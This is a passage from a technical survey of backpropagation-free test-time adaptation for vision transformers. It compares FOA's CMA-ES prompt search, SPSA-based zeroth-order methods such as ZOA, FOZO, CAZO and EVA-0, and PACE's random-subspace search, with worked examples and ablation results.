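The entropy of the predictions is the obvious fitness function, but minimising it can favour a prompt that makes the model give the same confident answer for every input. Suppose the model classifies three pictures, of a dog, a cat and a truck, and has three possible classes. With prompt A, it gives the right class a probability of 0.6 each time and the other two 0.2 each. With prompt B, it answers "dog" with a probability of 0.98 for all three pictures, which gives lower entropy but two wrong answers.

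Prompt A gets every picture right, with an entropy of 0.95 per picture, or 2.85 in total. Prompt B gets one picture right, with a total entropy of 0.34. CMA-ES favours lower entropy, so it ranks B first and moves its mean toward B. Later batches will not correct the mistake, because a prompt that produces the same answer for every picture has low entropy on any batch.

Real models fail in this way too. Niu and colleagues measured expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. When TENT's accuracy on fog fell to 2.3%, its calibration error was 93.5%, so the model was nearly certain of predictions that were almost always wrong. The most extreme case came from running CMA-ES with entropy on the normalization parameters instead of a prompt. Accuracy was 0.1%, chance level for 1,000 classes, and the calibration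 error was 99.0%.

Severe corruption adds a second problem because it makes the model's predictions so uncertain that, as Niu and colleagues argue, entropy is no longer a consistent way to compare candidates.

### Adding the source statistics

FOA adds a term that measures how closely the activations match those on undamaged pictures. Before deployment, the developers run some unlabelled source pictures through the model without a prompt. For each layer $i$, they record the mean $\mu_i^S$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i^S$ of the CLS token, separately for each of its 768 coordinates. The statistics for 12 layers come to 18,432 numbers, or about 74 kB at full precision, and the device doesn't need to store any source pictures.

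In use, the software computes the same quantities over the current batch $\mathcal{X}_t$, once for each candidate prompt $p$. The fitness function is

$$\mathcal{L}(p; \mathcal{X}_t) = \sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}_t} \sum_c -\hat{y}_c \log \hat{y}_c \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Bigl( \lVert \mu_i(\mathcal{X}_t) - \mu_i^S \rVert_2 + \lVert \sigma_i(\mathcal{X}_t) - \sigma_i^S \rVert_2 \Bigr),$$

where $\hat{y}_c$ is the probability the model gives to class $c$ for picture $x$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the statistics.

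In the same example, suppose the model has one layer and its CLS token is a single number, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on source pictures. Under prompt A, the three pictures still produce different tokens, with mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.9. Under prompt B, the tokens must be almost identical, since they all lead to the same answer. Suppose they have mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.1.

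| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Total entropy | 2.85 | 0.34 |
| Distance of the mean | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Distance of the standard deviation | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Fitness with λ = 2 | 2.85 + 0.8 = 3.65 | 0.34 + 4.8 = 5.14 |

Now A ranks first. The standard deviation matters because a collapsed model could in principle have the right mean, if it gave every picture the average token, but it could not have the right spread. The ranking also depends on the weight $\lambda$, and B would still rank first if $\lambda$ were below about 1.26.

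On ImageNet-C, Niu and colleagues use $\lambda = 0.4$ for batches of 64 and scale it in proportion to the batch size. This scaling is necessary because the entropy term is a sum over pictures and grows with the batch, while the distance between two averages does not.

The statistics cannot detect every kind of error. If a prompt swapped the features of dogs and trucks, a batch with equal numbers of each would keep the same means, standard deviations and entropy. FOA relies on such swaps being unlikely. That seems reasonable when the prompt is three vectors that are the same for every picture, but the fitness function does not guarantee it.

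### What each term contributes

Niu and colleagues tested the two terms separately on all 15 corruptions, with the final shift switched off.

| Fitness function | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 55.5 | 10.5 |
| Entropy only | 44.9 | 36.8 |
| Statistics only | 63.4 | 9.4 |
| Entropy and statistics | 65.4 | 3.3 |

With entropy alone as the objective, the search's accuracy falls 10.6 points below that of the unadapted model. The objective is at least partly the cause, because accuracy also falls, to 50.7%, when ordinary gradient descent replaces CMA-ES on the same three prompt vectors. TENT gains accuracy from entropy when it adjusts normalization parameters, which suggests that prompts are especially easy to push toward a degenerate answer.

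The statistics account for 7.9 of the 9.9 points gained. Entropy becomes useful once they are in place, adding the other 2.0 points. It also reduces the calibration error from 9.4% to 3.3%, although entropy alone had raised that error to 36.8%.

A likely reason is that corruption can make the model underconfident as well as wrong. On fog, the unadapted ViT-Base had an accuracy of 65.7% and a calibration error of 49.2%. Overconfidence alone could produce a calibration error of at most 34.3%, the share of predictions that were wrong, so the model must often have given low probabilities to correct answers. Lowering the entropy helps with this, provided something else prevents collapse.

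In the ablation, FOA gains almost ten points using CMA-ES on changing batches, although the BBTv2 paper predicted that such training would need a different optimizer. All 28 candidates are scored on the same 64 pictures, so a hard batch raises all their scores together and affects the ranking less. The search also does about as well as gradient descent on the same three vectors, which reached 64.6% with the full fitness function.

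With the final shift included, FOA reached an average accuracy of 66.3% and improved on the unadapted model for all 15 corruptions. The gain ranged from 3.4 points for changed brightness, where the unadapted model already scored 77.7%, to 35.1 points for altered contrast, where accuracy rose from 32.6% to 67.7%. Contrast alone accounts for 2.3 points of the 10.8-point average gain.

Quantized models gained somewhat less. Accuracy rose from 54.1% to 63.5% at 8 bits and from 47.7% to 55.8% at 6 bits. Much of the difference again comes from altered contrast, where FOA reached only 39.5% at 6 bits.

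FOA left ViT-Base's accuracy unchanged at 75.4% on ImageNet-V2, a set of newly collected photographs of the same 1,000 classes. That is almost ten points lower than the model's accuracy on the original photographs. The new photographs are undamaged, so their activation statistics are probably already close to the source statistics, which would leave little for the main term of the fitness function to correct. On ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white drawings, FOA raised accuracy from 44.9% to 49.9%.

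### How much the settings matter

FOA needs few source pictures. On Gaussian noise, Niu and colleagues varied the number from 16 to 1,600 and found that accuracy and calibration were stable from about 32 upwards. This is plausible from sampling theory, because a mean over 32 pictures is typically off by $1/\sqrt{32}$, or 18%, of a standard deviation in each coordinate, and the mean over a test batch of 64 is already off by 12.5%. The error in the source statistics is also the same for all candidates and batches, so it shifts the target slightly but adds no noise between batches.

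In the main experiments, the source statistics come from the ImageNet validation set. ImageNet-C consists of corrupted versions of those same pictures, so the search tries to match the statistics of the clean test pictures. A deployed camera would have to rely on other pictures. This probably gives the method only a small advantage in the experiments, because it uses no labels, only averages, and 32 of the 50,000 pictures are enough to compute them.

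The number of prompt vectors has little effect either. Niu and colleagues tried one to ten, and accuracy on Gaussian noise varied only slightly, with five or seven marginally better than three. They kept three for all the main experiments because a developer would normally have no test data for tuning the number.

The weight $\lambda$ had a similarly small effect on accuracy, which stayed between 61.1% and 61.8% on Gaussian noise as $\lambda$ varied from 0.1 to 1.0. Calibration was more sensitive, with an error of 5.9% at $\lambda = 0.1$ and 2.6% at $\lambda = 0.3$.

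Smoothing the statistics with a running average over earlier batches, which is meant to reduce the noise from a batch of only 64, can make accuracy much worse. Niu and colleagues tried this on ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, cartoons and other artistic versions of 200 ImageNet classes. Using the current batch alone gave 63.8% accuracy. Using a running average that gave the current batch a weight of $\beta = 0.1$ reduced accuracy to 47.8%, well below the unadapted model's 59.5%.

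The trouble is that the search can influence only the current batch. To bring the running average to the source mean, the current batch would need the mean

$$\mu_i(\mathcal{X}_t) = \mu_i^S + \frac{1-\beta}{\beta}\,\bigl(\mu_i^S - \bar{\mu}_i\bigr),$$

where $\bar{\mu}_i$ is the running average so far. With $\beta = 0.1$ the fraction is 9, so the best-scoring prompt would overshoot the source mean by nine times the earlier error. On Gaussian noise the same setting cost only half a point of accuracy, but the calibration error rose from 2.5% to 9.5%.

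### How little the covariance can change

The covariance matrix is the most elaborate part of CMA-ES, yet in FOA it can hardly change. For $n = 2{,}304$ numbers and 28 candidates, about $\mu_{\text{eff}} = 8.1$ candidates effectively contribute to each update. Hansen's default learning rates for the covariance are then

$$c_1 = \frac{2}{(n+1.3)^2 + \mu_{\text{eff}}} \approx 3.8 \times 10^{-7}, \qquad c_\mu = \frac{2\,(\mu_{\text{eff}} - 2 + 1/\mu_{\text{eff}})}{(n+2)^2 + \mu_{\text{eff}}} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{-6}.$$

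Over the 782 batches of one corruption, these add up to

$$782 \times (c_1 + c_\mu) \approx 0.0021.$$

The successful steps from a whole corruption therefore enter the matrix with a combined weight of about 0.2% of the starting matrix's weight. Even if the search continued through all 15 corruptions without a restart, the total would be only 3.2%. The camera would need about 368,000 batches, or 23.5 million pictures, for the new data to weigh as much as the starting matrix.

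This was calculated from the default settings, not measured in a running search. Niu and colleagues built their released code on pycma, a standard CMA-ES library, and their usage example passes only the model and $\lambda$ to FOA. That is consistent with the default learning rates, but the code could still override them.

A direction in which the search keeps moving can change by more than 0.2%. The path term adds $c_1 p_c p_c^{\top}$ in each generation, and the squared length of the path $p_c$ would be about $n$ if the ranking were random. If a path of that length always pointed the same way, the variance along it would grow by $782 \times c_1 \times 2{,}304$, or roughly two thirds. The cloud would stretch noticeably in that direction and stay almost unchanged in the other 2,303.

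The step size adapts much faster. Its learning rate is $c_\sigma = (\mu_{\text{eff}} + 2)/(n + \mu_{\text{eff}} + 5) \approx 0.0044$, so it averages over roughly the last 230 batches and can change within one corruption. At these learning rates, FOA behaves almost like a search with a round cloud, a moving mean and an adapting step size, a design that Cai, Huang and He later chose on purpose for language models.

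Increasing the number of prompt vectors from one to ten barely changes accuracy, even though the covariance then adapts roughly a hundred times more slowly. This supports the same conclusion, but only indirectly, because more vectors also enlarge the search space. Running FOA with the covariance held fixed would be a direct test, but the published ablations do not include it.

If the matrix does contribute little, a small device would do better without it. It has 5.3 million entries, which take 42 MB at eight bytes each, about half as much as the weights of an 8-bit ViT-Base. The search's own arithmetic would take 0.16 seconds per candidate, or 4.5 seconds per batch, by Hansen's estimate for a Pentium 4.

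CMA-ES failed when Niu and colleagues applied it to the roughly 38,000 normalization parameters. Accuracy was 0.1% with entropy as the objective, and switching to the better objective, the full fitness function, did not raise it. They attribute the failure to the number of dimensions.

That may be only part of the explanation, because Cai and colleagues got useful results searching 51,200 prompt numbers with a round cloud, although they had labels and could reuse their data. The starting step size may also have contributed. Adding random values with a spread of one to every normalization scale would disturb all 12 layers at once, which might make all 28 candidates useless from the first batch. Whether this happened depends on the step size in that experiment, but the paper gives the step size only for the prompt search.

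### Where a prompt does not fit

In a transformer, three extra tokens at the input can influence every other token in every layer. Convolutional networks have no tokens, and their layers compute each value from a small neighbourhood in the image, so there is no place to add an input that influences every value.

For ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, Niu and colleagues used a new 7-by-7 convolution layer in place of a prompt. They passed the picture through this layer, added the result to the picture, and used CMA-ES to search for the layer's weights. On Gaussian noise, accuracy rose from 3.0% to 22.6%. Replacing the recorded batch normalization statistics with those of the test batch, which needs no search, gave 16.0%, and TENT reached 29.4%.

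They attribute the gap to the local nature of convolution. Another possible reason is that the search could change only the network's input. Adding a filtered copy of a picture to the picture itself amounts to applying the same filter at every position. This can smooth out some of the noise before the picture enters the network, but it cannot correct problems that arise inside the network. TENT, by contrast, adjusts scales and offsets throughout the network.

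*ZOTTA* (2026), which proposes a forward-only method that estimates gradients instead, describes FOA's prompts as designed specifically for vision transformers and hard to apply to convolutional networks. The restriction seems slightly looser. Niu and colleagues also tested VisionMamba, which processes a sequence of patch tokens but mixes them with a state space model, a kind of recurrent computation, instead of attention. Adding prompts to the sequence raised accuracy on Gaussian noise from 40.9% to 49.6%, compared with 49.2% for TENT. Prompts therefore need a model that accepts extra tokens and lets them affect the rest of the sequence.

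Even a suitable transformer may be hard to extend once it is on a device. The three prompt vectors lengthen the sequence from 197 tokens to 200, so a model compiled for exactly 197 would have to be recompiled. The fitness function also uses the CLS token after every layer, which an inference file that returns only class probabilities does not provide.

Quantizers can cause a similar problem, because developers fix their scales and zero-points in advance. If all tokens share these settings, an added token can use them too, and FOA did run on ViT-Base at 8 and 6 bits. But a quantizer with separate settings for each token position would have none for the three new positions. The usual calibration on clean images could not supply them, because the prompt does not exist until the search begins, so someone would have to choose them another way.

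Even where a prompt can be used, it may be too limited. Sójka et al. (2026) list the restriction to input prompts among the reasons existing forward-only methods struggle with complex distribution shifts. The experiments with gradients support this view, since optimizing the same fitness function reached 64.6% through the prompt and 70.5% through the normalization parameters. A better search over the same three prompt vectors would probably not close that gap.

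Deng and colleagues instead object that the ranking of the candidates is too weak a signal when only two forward passes are available. A ranking of 28 candidates carries a lot of information because there are about $3 \times 10^{29}$ possible orders, but a ranking of two shows only which prompt scored better, not by how much.

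## Estimating a gradient from differences in loss

When a search can try only two settings per batch, it helps to know how much lower the loss was with one than with the other. Zeroth-order methods use that difference to estimate a gradient, then update the parameters as gradient descent would. The usual estimator is simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which James Spall published in 1992.

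### Simultaneous perturbation

The obvious way to measure a gradient with forward passes is to change one parameter at a time and record how the loss changes. For the 2,304 numbers in FOA's prompt, this would take 2,305 passes per batch. SPSA changes all the parameters at once, along a random vector $z$. Its entries are independent, with mean zero and variance one. They can be normally distributed, for example, or take the values +1 and −1 with equal probability. The two-sided version compares two points on opposite sides of the current parameters $\theta$:

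$$\hat g = \frac{\mathcal{L}(\theta + \epsilon z) - \mathcal{L}(\theta - \epsilon z)}{2\epsilon}\, z.$$

The fraction is a single number, the slope of the loss along $z$. Multiplying it by $z$ gives a vector with one entry per parameter. The update $\theta - \eta \hat g$ then moves along $z$ or against it, whichever lowers the loss, and moves further if the slope is steeper. The one-sided version uses the current parameters as one of the two points:

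$$\hat g = \frac{\mathcal{L}(\theta + \epsilon z) - \mathcal{L}(\theta)}{\epsilon}\, z.$$

Take the loss $p_1^2 + 4p_2^2$ at the point $(1, 1)$, where its value is 5 and its gradient is $(2, 8)$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the two-sided formula gives these estimates:

| Direction $z$ | Loss at $\theta + 0.1z$ | Loss at $\theta - 0.1z$ | Slope | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 4.45 | 5.65 | −6 | (−6, 6) |
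| (1, 1) | 6.05 | 4.05 | 10 | (10, 10) |
| Average | | | | (2, 8) |

Neither estimate is close to the gradient. The one from $(1, -1)$ even has the wrong sign for $p_1$, so an update based on it would raise $p_1$ when it should lower it. But the average of the two estimates equals the gradient exactly.

The errors arise because the slope along $z$ mixes the effects of all the parameters. For entries of +1 and −1 and a small $\epsilon$, the estimate for parameter $i$ is

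$$\hat g_i = g_i + \sum_{j \neq i} g_j\, z_i z_j.$$

This estimate is 2 plus or minus 8 for $p_1$ and 8 plus or minus 2 for $p_2$. The unwanted terms average out over many random directions, but in a single estimate the term from a steep parameter can be much larger than the slope of a flat one. Averaging $n$ estimates reduces the typical error by a factor of $\sqrt n$ and takes $2n$ passes.

Chen and colleagues argue that this mixing makes entropy a riskier objective for zeroth-order methods than for backpropagation. A model can lower its entropy by scaling up all its output scores, which makes it more confident without changing any answer. Entropy changes steeply in that useless direction, which adds noise to the slope estimates for all other directions. When they lowered entropy by similar amounts with both kinds of update, the zeroth-order updates increased the output scores much more.

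One-sided estimates have an additional error from the curvature of the loss. In the example, the loss curves upward, so the slopes come out as −5.5 and 10.5 instead of −6 and 10. This error cancels in the two-sided difference. A smaller $\epsilon$ also reduces the error, but it makes the difference in loss smaller too, and rounding inside a quantized model can hide a small difference. When Deng and colleagues adapted an 8-bit ResNet-50 with one-sided estimates, accuracy was 35.0% with $\epsilon = 0.01$, compared with 30.7% with 0.05 and 33.7% with 0.005.

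### Why the parameter count may matter less than it seems

With more parameters, each entry of the estimate contains more unwanted terms. For $d$ parameters, the squared length of a single estimate averages about $d$ times that of the gradient. (In the example, it averages 136, twice the gradient's 68.) The usual analysis assumes that the loss is smooth, meaning that its curvature never exceeds some value $\ell$. The expected loss after one update is then at most about

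$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) - \eta \lVert g \rVert^2 + \frac{\ell}{2}\, \eta^2 d\, \lVert g \rVert^2.$$

The best step size is $\eta = 1/(\ell d)$, which guarantees $1/d$ of the improvement that an exact gradient step would. With $d = 2{,}304$ prompt numbers, the 782 batches of one corruption would together guarantee about a third of the improvement from one exact step.

In practice, zeroth-order methods do much better than this. Malladi and colleagues gave an explanation in 2023 with MeZO, a method that fine-tunes large language models using forward passes alone. The bound above treats every direction as if it had the maximum curvature $\ell$, but noise in a direction where the loss is flat does no harm. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, its trace is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. Using this sum in place of $\ell d$ changes the slowdown from about $d$ to about

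$$r = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(H)}{\ell},$$

which is called the effective rank. The example has curvatures of 2 and 8, so $r = 10/8 = 1.25$. Adding 1,000 parameters that have no effect on the loss would raise $d$ to 1,002 but leave $r$ at 1.25. The estimates would then contain 1,000 random entries that make no difference.

If the loss is smooth and its effective rank near the current parameters is at most $r$, the expected improvement per step provably depends on $r$ and not on $d$. The proof does not show that $r$ is small, so that assumption has to be checked for each kind of model and loss.

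Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Curvature-Aware Zeroth-Order Optimization for Memory-Efficient Test-Time Adaptation*, checked this assumption for ViT-Base. They updated an adapter, a small trainable module inserted at the model's third layer. On images with Gaussian noise, the 20 largest curvatures made up more than 96% of the total throughout 100 updates. They estimated the effective rank at 0.22% of the number of parameters, which would be fewer than ten dimensions for an adapter with a few thousand parameters. These results support the assumption, but they cover only one corruption and one kind of parameter.

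Even so, a direction along which the loss is flat for one batch may not stay flat when the images change. Chen and colleagues found that random updates accumulate and move the weights away from their pretrained values, more than backpropagation did. Pulling a ResNet-50's parameters back toward their original values raised accuracy only from 44.9% to 45.4% when they reset the model before each corruption, but from 40.8% to 45.6% when they never reset it.

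### ZOA: one ordinary pass and one perturbed pass

Deng and colleagues use the one-sided estimator in ZOA (zeroth-order adaptation), their 2025 method for quantized models. For each batch, it works as follows:

1. The model runs with its current parameters. The device outputs these predictions, and the software computes the loss from the same run.
2. The software adds a small random vector to the parameters, and the model runs on the batch again.
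3. The difference between the two losses gives the gradient estimate, and the software takes one gradient step.

The loss combines entropy and source statistics, as in FOA. The unperturbed model makes all predictions, so a bad perturbation cannot spoil them. But it predicts each batch before the update, so the update helps only later batches.

ZOA adapts the normalization parameters in all but the first layer and the last three, about 26,000 parameters in ViT-Base. The full method has a memory of past corruptions, but Deng and colleagues tested a version without it on an 8-bit ViT-Base. In one run through the 15 corruptions, this version reached 59.7% accuracy, compared with 58.0% for FOA with two candidates and 54.2% without adaptation. After ten runs, ZOA without the memory reached 60.2% and FOA 58.2%.

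Because ZOA adds no tokens, it also suits models where adding a prompt is difficult. Deng and colleagues tested an 8-bit VisionMamba whose quantizer has separate settings for each token. FOA with two candidates raised accuracy only from 43.7% to 43.9%, while ZOA reached 46.1% in the first run. On an 8-bit ResNet-50, ZOA reached 32.8% and FOA 24.9%. However, switching to the test batch's normalization statistics gave 31.6%, so the gradient estimates may have added little on that model.

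### FOZO: two mirrored prompts

*FOZO* (Wang and Wang, 2026) applies the two-sided estimator to three prompt vectors, the same number FOA uses. The model runs once with the prompt $P + \epsilon z$ and once with $P - \epsilon z$, and the difference in loss gives the update. The device outputs the predictions from the better run.

Their loss also combines entropy with source statistics, but it divides the CLS tokens into two groups, one from the first six layers and one from the last six. Each group has one mean and one standard deviation per coordinate, so the device stores 3,072 numbers instead of FOA's 18,432. However, errors can cancel within a group. For example, if the values are too high after layer 2 and too low after layer 5, the group's mean can still be right.

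The size of the perturbation changes over time:

$$\epsilon_t = \begin{cases} \epsilon_0 & \text{if } \mathcal{L}_t > 1.05\, \bar{\mathcal{L}}_t, \\ \max(\epsilon_{\min},\; 0.9\, \epsilon_{t-1}) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\bar{\mathcal{L}}_t$ is a running average of the loss. The perturbation starts large and shrinks by 10% per batch, so it can fall to a tenth of its starting size in 22 batches. If the loss rises more than 5% above its average, for example because rain has started, the perturbation returns to its starting size. Some resets probably happen by chance, since the loss on 64 pictures can easily vary by a few percent.

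Wang and Wang also give a convergence bound. After $T$ updates with $n$ random directions each,

$$\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbb{E}\lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}(P_t) \rVert^2 \;\le\; b_1 + b_2 + b_3.$$

The left side is the average squared length of the gradient, which is small when the prompt stays near points where no small change would lower the loss. On the right:

- $b_1 = (\mathcal{L}(P_0) - \mathcal{L}^*)/(T\eta)$ is the gap between the starting loss and a lower bound on the loss, divided by the number of updates and the step size. It vanishes as $T$ grows.
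- $b_2 = C\ell\epsilon_t^2 r$ is the error from measuring the slope over a finite distance, with $C$ a constant. It shrinks with the perturbation, which is the theoretical reason for the decay.
- $b_3 = \eta\ell\gamma\sigma^2/2$ is the noise from random directions and changing batches. Here $\sigma^2$ limits the squared length of a batch's gradient, and $\gamma$ is proportional to $r/n$. This term does not vanish with time, so with a fixed step size the prompt ends up moving around within some region instead of settling.

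The proof in the supplement to *FOZO* has two weak points. It derives a bound on the loss's third derivatives from the smoothness assumption, which bounds only the second derivatives. It also bounds the squared length of the estimate by about $r/n$ times that of the gradient, when the true factor is about $d/n$ whatever the rank. MeZO's argument avoids this second problem by weighting each direction by its curvature, so a bound of the same form could probably be proved that way. Even a corrected proof would cover only the unlabelled loss on a fixed distribution of images, and would not guarantee better accuracy.

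The ablation adds the components one at a time, using 5,000 pictures per corruption:

| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 55.1 |
| Zeroth-order search with entropy | 57.3 |
| Adding the grouped statistics | 60.1 |
| Adding the changing perturbation size | 62.7 |

The final figure matches FOZO's result with 28 passes per batch (62.67%) rather than two (59.52%), so these gains probably apply to the slower version. In a longer test with the full set of pictures, FOZO reached 66.6% after 1,400 seconds with the changing perturbation size and 63.4% without it, while FOA reached 65.7%. With two passes, shrinking the perturbation by 90% per batch instead of 10% lowered accuracy only from 59.52% to 59.13%. Wang and Wang do not compare the two groups of layers with FOA's separate layers, so it is unclear whether grouping helps.

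### Choosing better directions

If the loss curves strongly in only a few directions, treating all directions alike seems wasteful. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose CAZO (curvature-aware zeroth-order optimization), which uses the two-sided formula but draws each parameter's perturbation with its own variance. The variances are the inverse of a running average of squared gradient estimates:

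$$D_t = (1 - \nu)\, D_{t-1} + \nu\, \hat g_{t-1}^2, \qquad u \sim \mathcal{N}\bigl(0,\, \mathrm{diag}(D_t)^{-1}\bigr),$$

apart from a correction for the first few steps. The squaring is done entry by entry, and $\nu = 0.8$ works best. Parameters with large recent estimates thus get small perturbations, and the others get large ones.

On ImageNet-C, with a reset before each corruption, CAZO clearly beat the same method with equal variances:

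| Method | Directions per batch | Passes per batch | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal variances | 20 | 40 | 62.9 |
| CAZO | 2 | 4 | 65.2 |
| CAZO | 4 | 8 | 67.2 |
| CAZO | 8 | 16 | 67.9 |
| CAZO | 20 | 40 | 69.0 |

The difference was similar on a 6-bit model, where CAZO reached 61.2% and equal variances 55.6%.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to curvature, but $D_t$ is a poor measure of it. It contains squared slopes instead of second derivatives, and the estimates of those slopes are noisy. Averaging $k$ directions with equal variances gives an expected square of

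$$\mathbb{E}\,\hat g_i^2 = g_i^2 + \frac{\lVert g \rVert^2 + g_i^2}{k}.$$

The term $\lVert g \rVert^2 / k$ is the same for every parameter. With $k = 20$, a parameter stands out only if it accounts for roughly a twentieth of the gradient's squared length. Few of several thousand parameters can do so, and most of the differences within $D_t$ are therefore probably due to chance.

$D_t$ also sets the overall size of the perturbations and steps. Zhang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.01 for both versions, so part of the improvement may come from CAZO taking more suitable step sizes. Tuning the learning rate for the equal-variance version would help show how much. This cannot be determined from their convergence bound, because it grows with $d(d+2)$ and does not use the low effective rank.

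EVA-0, a method by Chen and colleagues, explores more directions with the same number of passes. ZOA and FOZO use one random vector for the whole batch, so two passes explore only one direction. EVA-0 gives each picture its own vector, so two passes over 64 pictures explore 64 directions. On Gaussian noise, this raised the similarity between the estimate and the backpropagation gradient from 0.015 to 0.190. With the same loss, it raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 41.3% to 44.9%.

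EVA-0 also uses two-sided estimates without a third pass for the prediction. It averages the outputs of the two perturbed models:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[f_{\theta + \epsilon z}(x) + f_{\theta - \epsilon z}(x)\bigr] = f_\theta(x) + O(\epsilon^2).$$

The changes proportional to $\epsilon$ cancel, so the average is close to what the unperturbed model would output. Chen and colleagues found that two-sided estimates adapted ViT-Base better than one-sided estimates, which were also more sensitive to the perturbation's size.

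### Does ranking explain why CMA-ES falls behind?

Wang and Wang compared the methods with two passes per batch on a stream of 5,000 pictures from each corruption, without resetting the model between corruptions.

| Method | Numbers adapted | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0 | 55.57 |
| FOA, two candidates | 2,304 | 58.13 |
| ZOA | 26,145 | 58.56 |
| FOZO | 2,304 | 59.52 |

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* credits ZOA with showing that SPSA learns more efficiently than CMA-ES with two forward passes. Deng and colleagues attribute this to the information CMA-ES discards when it ranks candidates. Their direct evidence is a comparison on a single corruption, Gaussian noise, where SPSA improved faster and ended higher.

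A simple calculation gives an idea of how much ranking should cost. Suppose the loss differences contain no noise, the curvature is spread over many directions, and each method uses its best step size. The expected improvement per batch, relative to the two-sided estimate, is then:

| Rule | Relative improvement |
|---|---|
| Mirrored pair, step proportional to the loss difference | 1 |
| Mirrored pair, fixed step toward the better side | $2/\pi \approx 0.64$ |
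| Two unrelated candidates, move to the better one | $1/\pi \approx 0.32$ |

Ignoring the size of the difference loses about a third of the improvement. CMA-ES with two candidates follows the last rule, moving all the way to the better candidate, which halves the remaining improvement. The candidates are independent random draws, so the move includes whatever they have in common, and the comparison gives no information about that part. Using only the ranking should therefore reduce the improvement, but it accounts for only about half of the expected disadvantage.

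In Wang and Wang's experiments, FOZO's lead over FOA hardly changed with the number of passes. It was 1.39 points with two passes and 1.35 with 28, where FOZO reached 62.67% and FOA 61.32%. A ranking of more candidates is more informative, so the gap should have shrunk if ranking were the main reason FOA falls behind. Something else seems to cause much of the difference.

One possible explanation is that FOZO changes its perturbation size, while FOA's step size adapts very slowly. With two candidates, Hansen's default settings average over about 770 batches, and the whole test has only 1,185. The grouped statistics may also contribute. ZOA differs from FOA in even more ways, since it adapts other parameters and weights the loss differently. Running FOZO with only the sign of each loss difference would be a direct test, but neither paper reports one.

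Another comparison by Chen and colleagues does not settle the question either. They adapted only the prompt, without source statistics, and their method reached 64.1% with two passes, compared with 58.8% for FOA. But FOA minimized plain entropy, while their method minimized a version that scaling up the outputs cannot lower. FOA's accuracy in this test fell to around 55% with larger budgets, so minimizing a flawed objective more thoroughly made the results worse.

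The ranking of the zeroth-order methods also varies. When Chen and colleagues repeated the continual test with all 50,000 images per corruption, ZOA reached 61.1% and FOZO 60.8%, both well below FOA's 66.6% with 28 candidates. EVA-0 reached 67.0% with two passes.

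## Searching normalization parameters in a small subspace

FOA and FOZO adjust only a prompt, so they can find only the improvements that a prompt can express. Niu and colleagues tried applying CMA-ES directly to ViT-Base's normalization parameters, but it failed. To get around this, *Subspace Optimization for Backpropagation-Free Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, by Sójka, Cygert and Masana, proposes PACE (Projected Adaptation via Covariance Evolution), which searches over only 2,304 numbers, the same number as FOA, and expands each candidate into changes to the normalization parameters.

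### Prompts against normalization parameters

Sójka and colleagues first trained either three prompt vectors or the normalization parameters on ImageNet-C, using the true labels and ordinary gradients instead of search. The normalization parameters did better at every learning rate they tried.

With true labels, the loss measures error directly, so a misleading fitness function cannot explain the difference. A weak search cannot explain it either. The normalization parameters seem able to correct more of the shift, as Niu and colleagues' experiment using gradients without labels also suggested. But the test does not show that a search using only forward passes can find those corrections.

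### How many directions matter

Black-Box Tuning searched a random slice of a large space. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, 2018) had earlier used such slices to measure how hard a training problem is. Its example has 1,000 parameters in ten groups of 100, where the first group has to sum to 1, the second to 2, and so on. These ten conditions leave 990 independent directions in which one can move from any solution and still have a solution. A random slice will almost surely contain a solution if it has ten or more dimensions, and almost surely won't if it has fewer.

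This guarantee holds when the solutions form a flat surface. That is not generally true of neural networks, so their dimension has to be measured experimentally. For a network with 199,210 parameters that recognizes handwritten digits, Li and colleagues needed to adjust about 750 numbers to reach 90% of the accuracy of full training. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) cautions that these estimates depend on the optimizer and on how much extra loss one tolerates.

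Sójka and colleagues performed test-time adaptation on ViT-Base's normalization parameters, using gradients of FOA's fitness function, and collected 11,729 batch gradients from all 15 corruptions. Only 566 directions accounted for 90% of the variance in these gradients.

Two papers on gradient-based adaptation also report low-dimensional gradients. According to *Lifelong Test-Time Adaptation via Online Learning in Tracked Low-Dimensional Subspace* (2025), images on which the model is confident and right produce highly correlated gradients, while confident mistakes produce scattered ones. *Blocking the Leakage* (2026) finds that reliable gradients concentrate in a stable, low-dimensional subspace. Both methods use this structure to filter out harmful updates. A random subspace can't do this because it contains about the same small share of every direction.

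PACE uses 2,304 dimensions instead of 566 because its subspace is random and does not line up with the important directions. Sójka and colleagues say that the extra dimensions make the subspace more likely to contain good solutions. PACE leaves the first layer and the last three unchanged, and the eight layers in between have 24,576 normalization parameters. (The paper's main text gives 34,800, which does not match this list of layers.) By a rough calculation, a vector in a random subspace of 2,304 dimensions can produce any desired change along the 566 important directions, but it typically has to be almost four times as long as that change, compared with about 11 times as long in a subspace of 768 dimensions. The rest of its length goes into other directions, where it will hopefully do little harm.

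Accuracy rose from 63.8% with 300 dimensions to 65.4% with 768 and 67.0% with 2,304, then fell to 66.5% with 3,000. Sójka and colleagues suspect that 28 candidates per batch are too few to search the largest space.

### The Fastfood transform

An ordinary random matrix that turns 2,304 numbers into 24,576 has 56.6 million entries. At four bytes each they take 216 MB, about two thirds as much as ViT-Base's own weights at full precision. PACE replaces this matrix with the Fastfood transform, which Le, Sarlos and Smola (2014), in *Fastfood*, developed to speed up an older family of machine-learning methods. It is a product of simple steps that together behave much like a dense random matrix:

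$$W v \approx S\,H\,G\,\Pi\,H\,B\,v.$$

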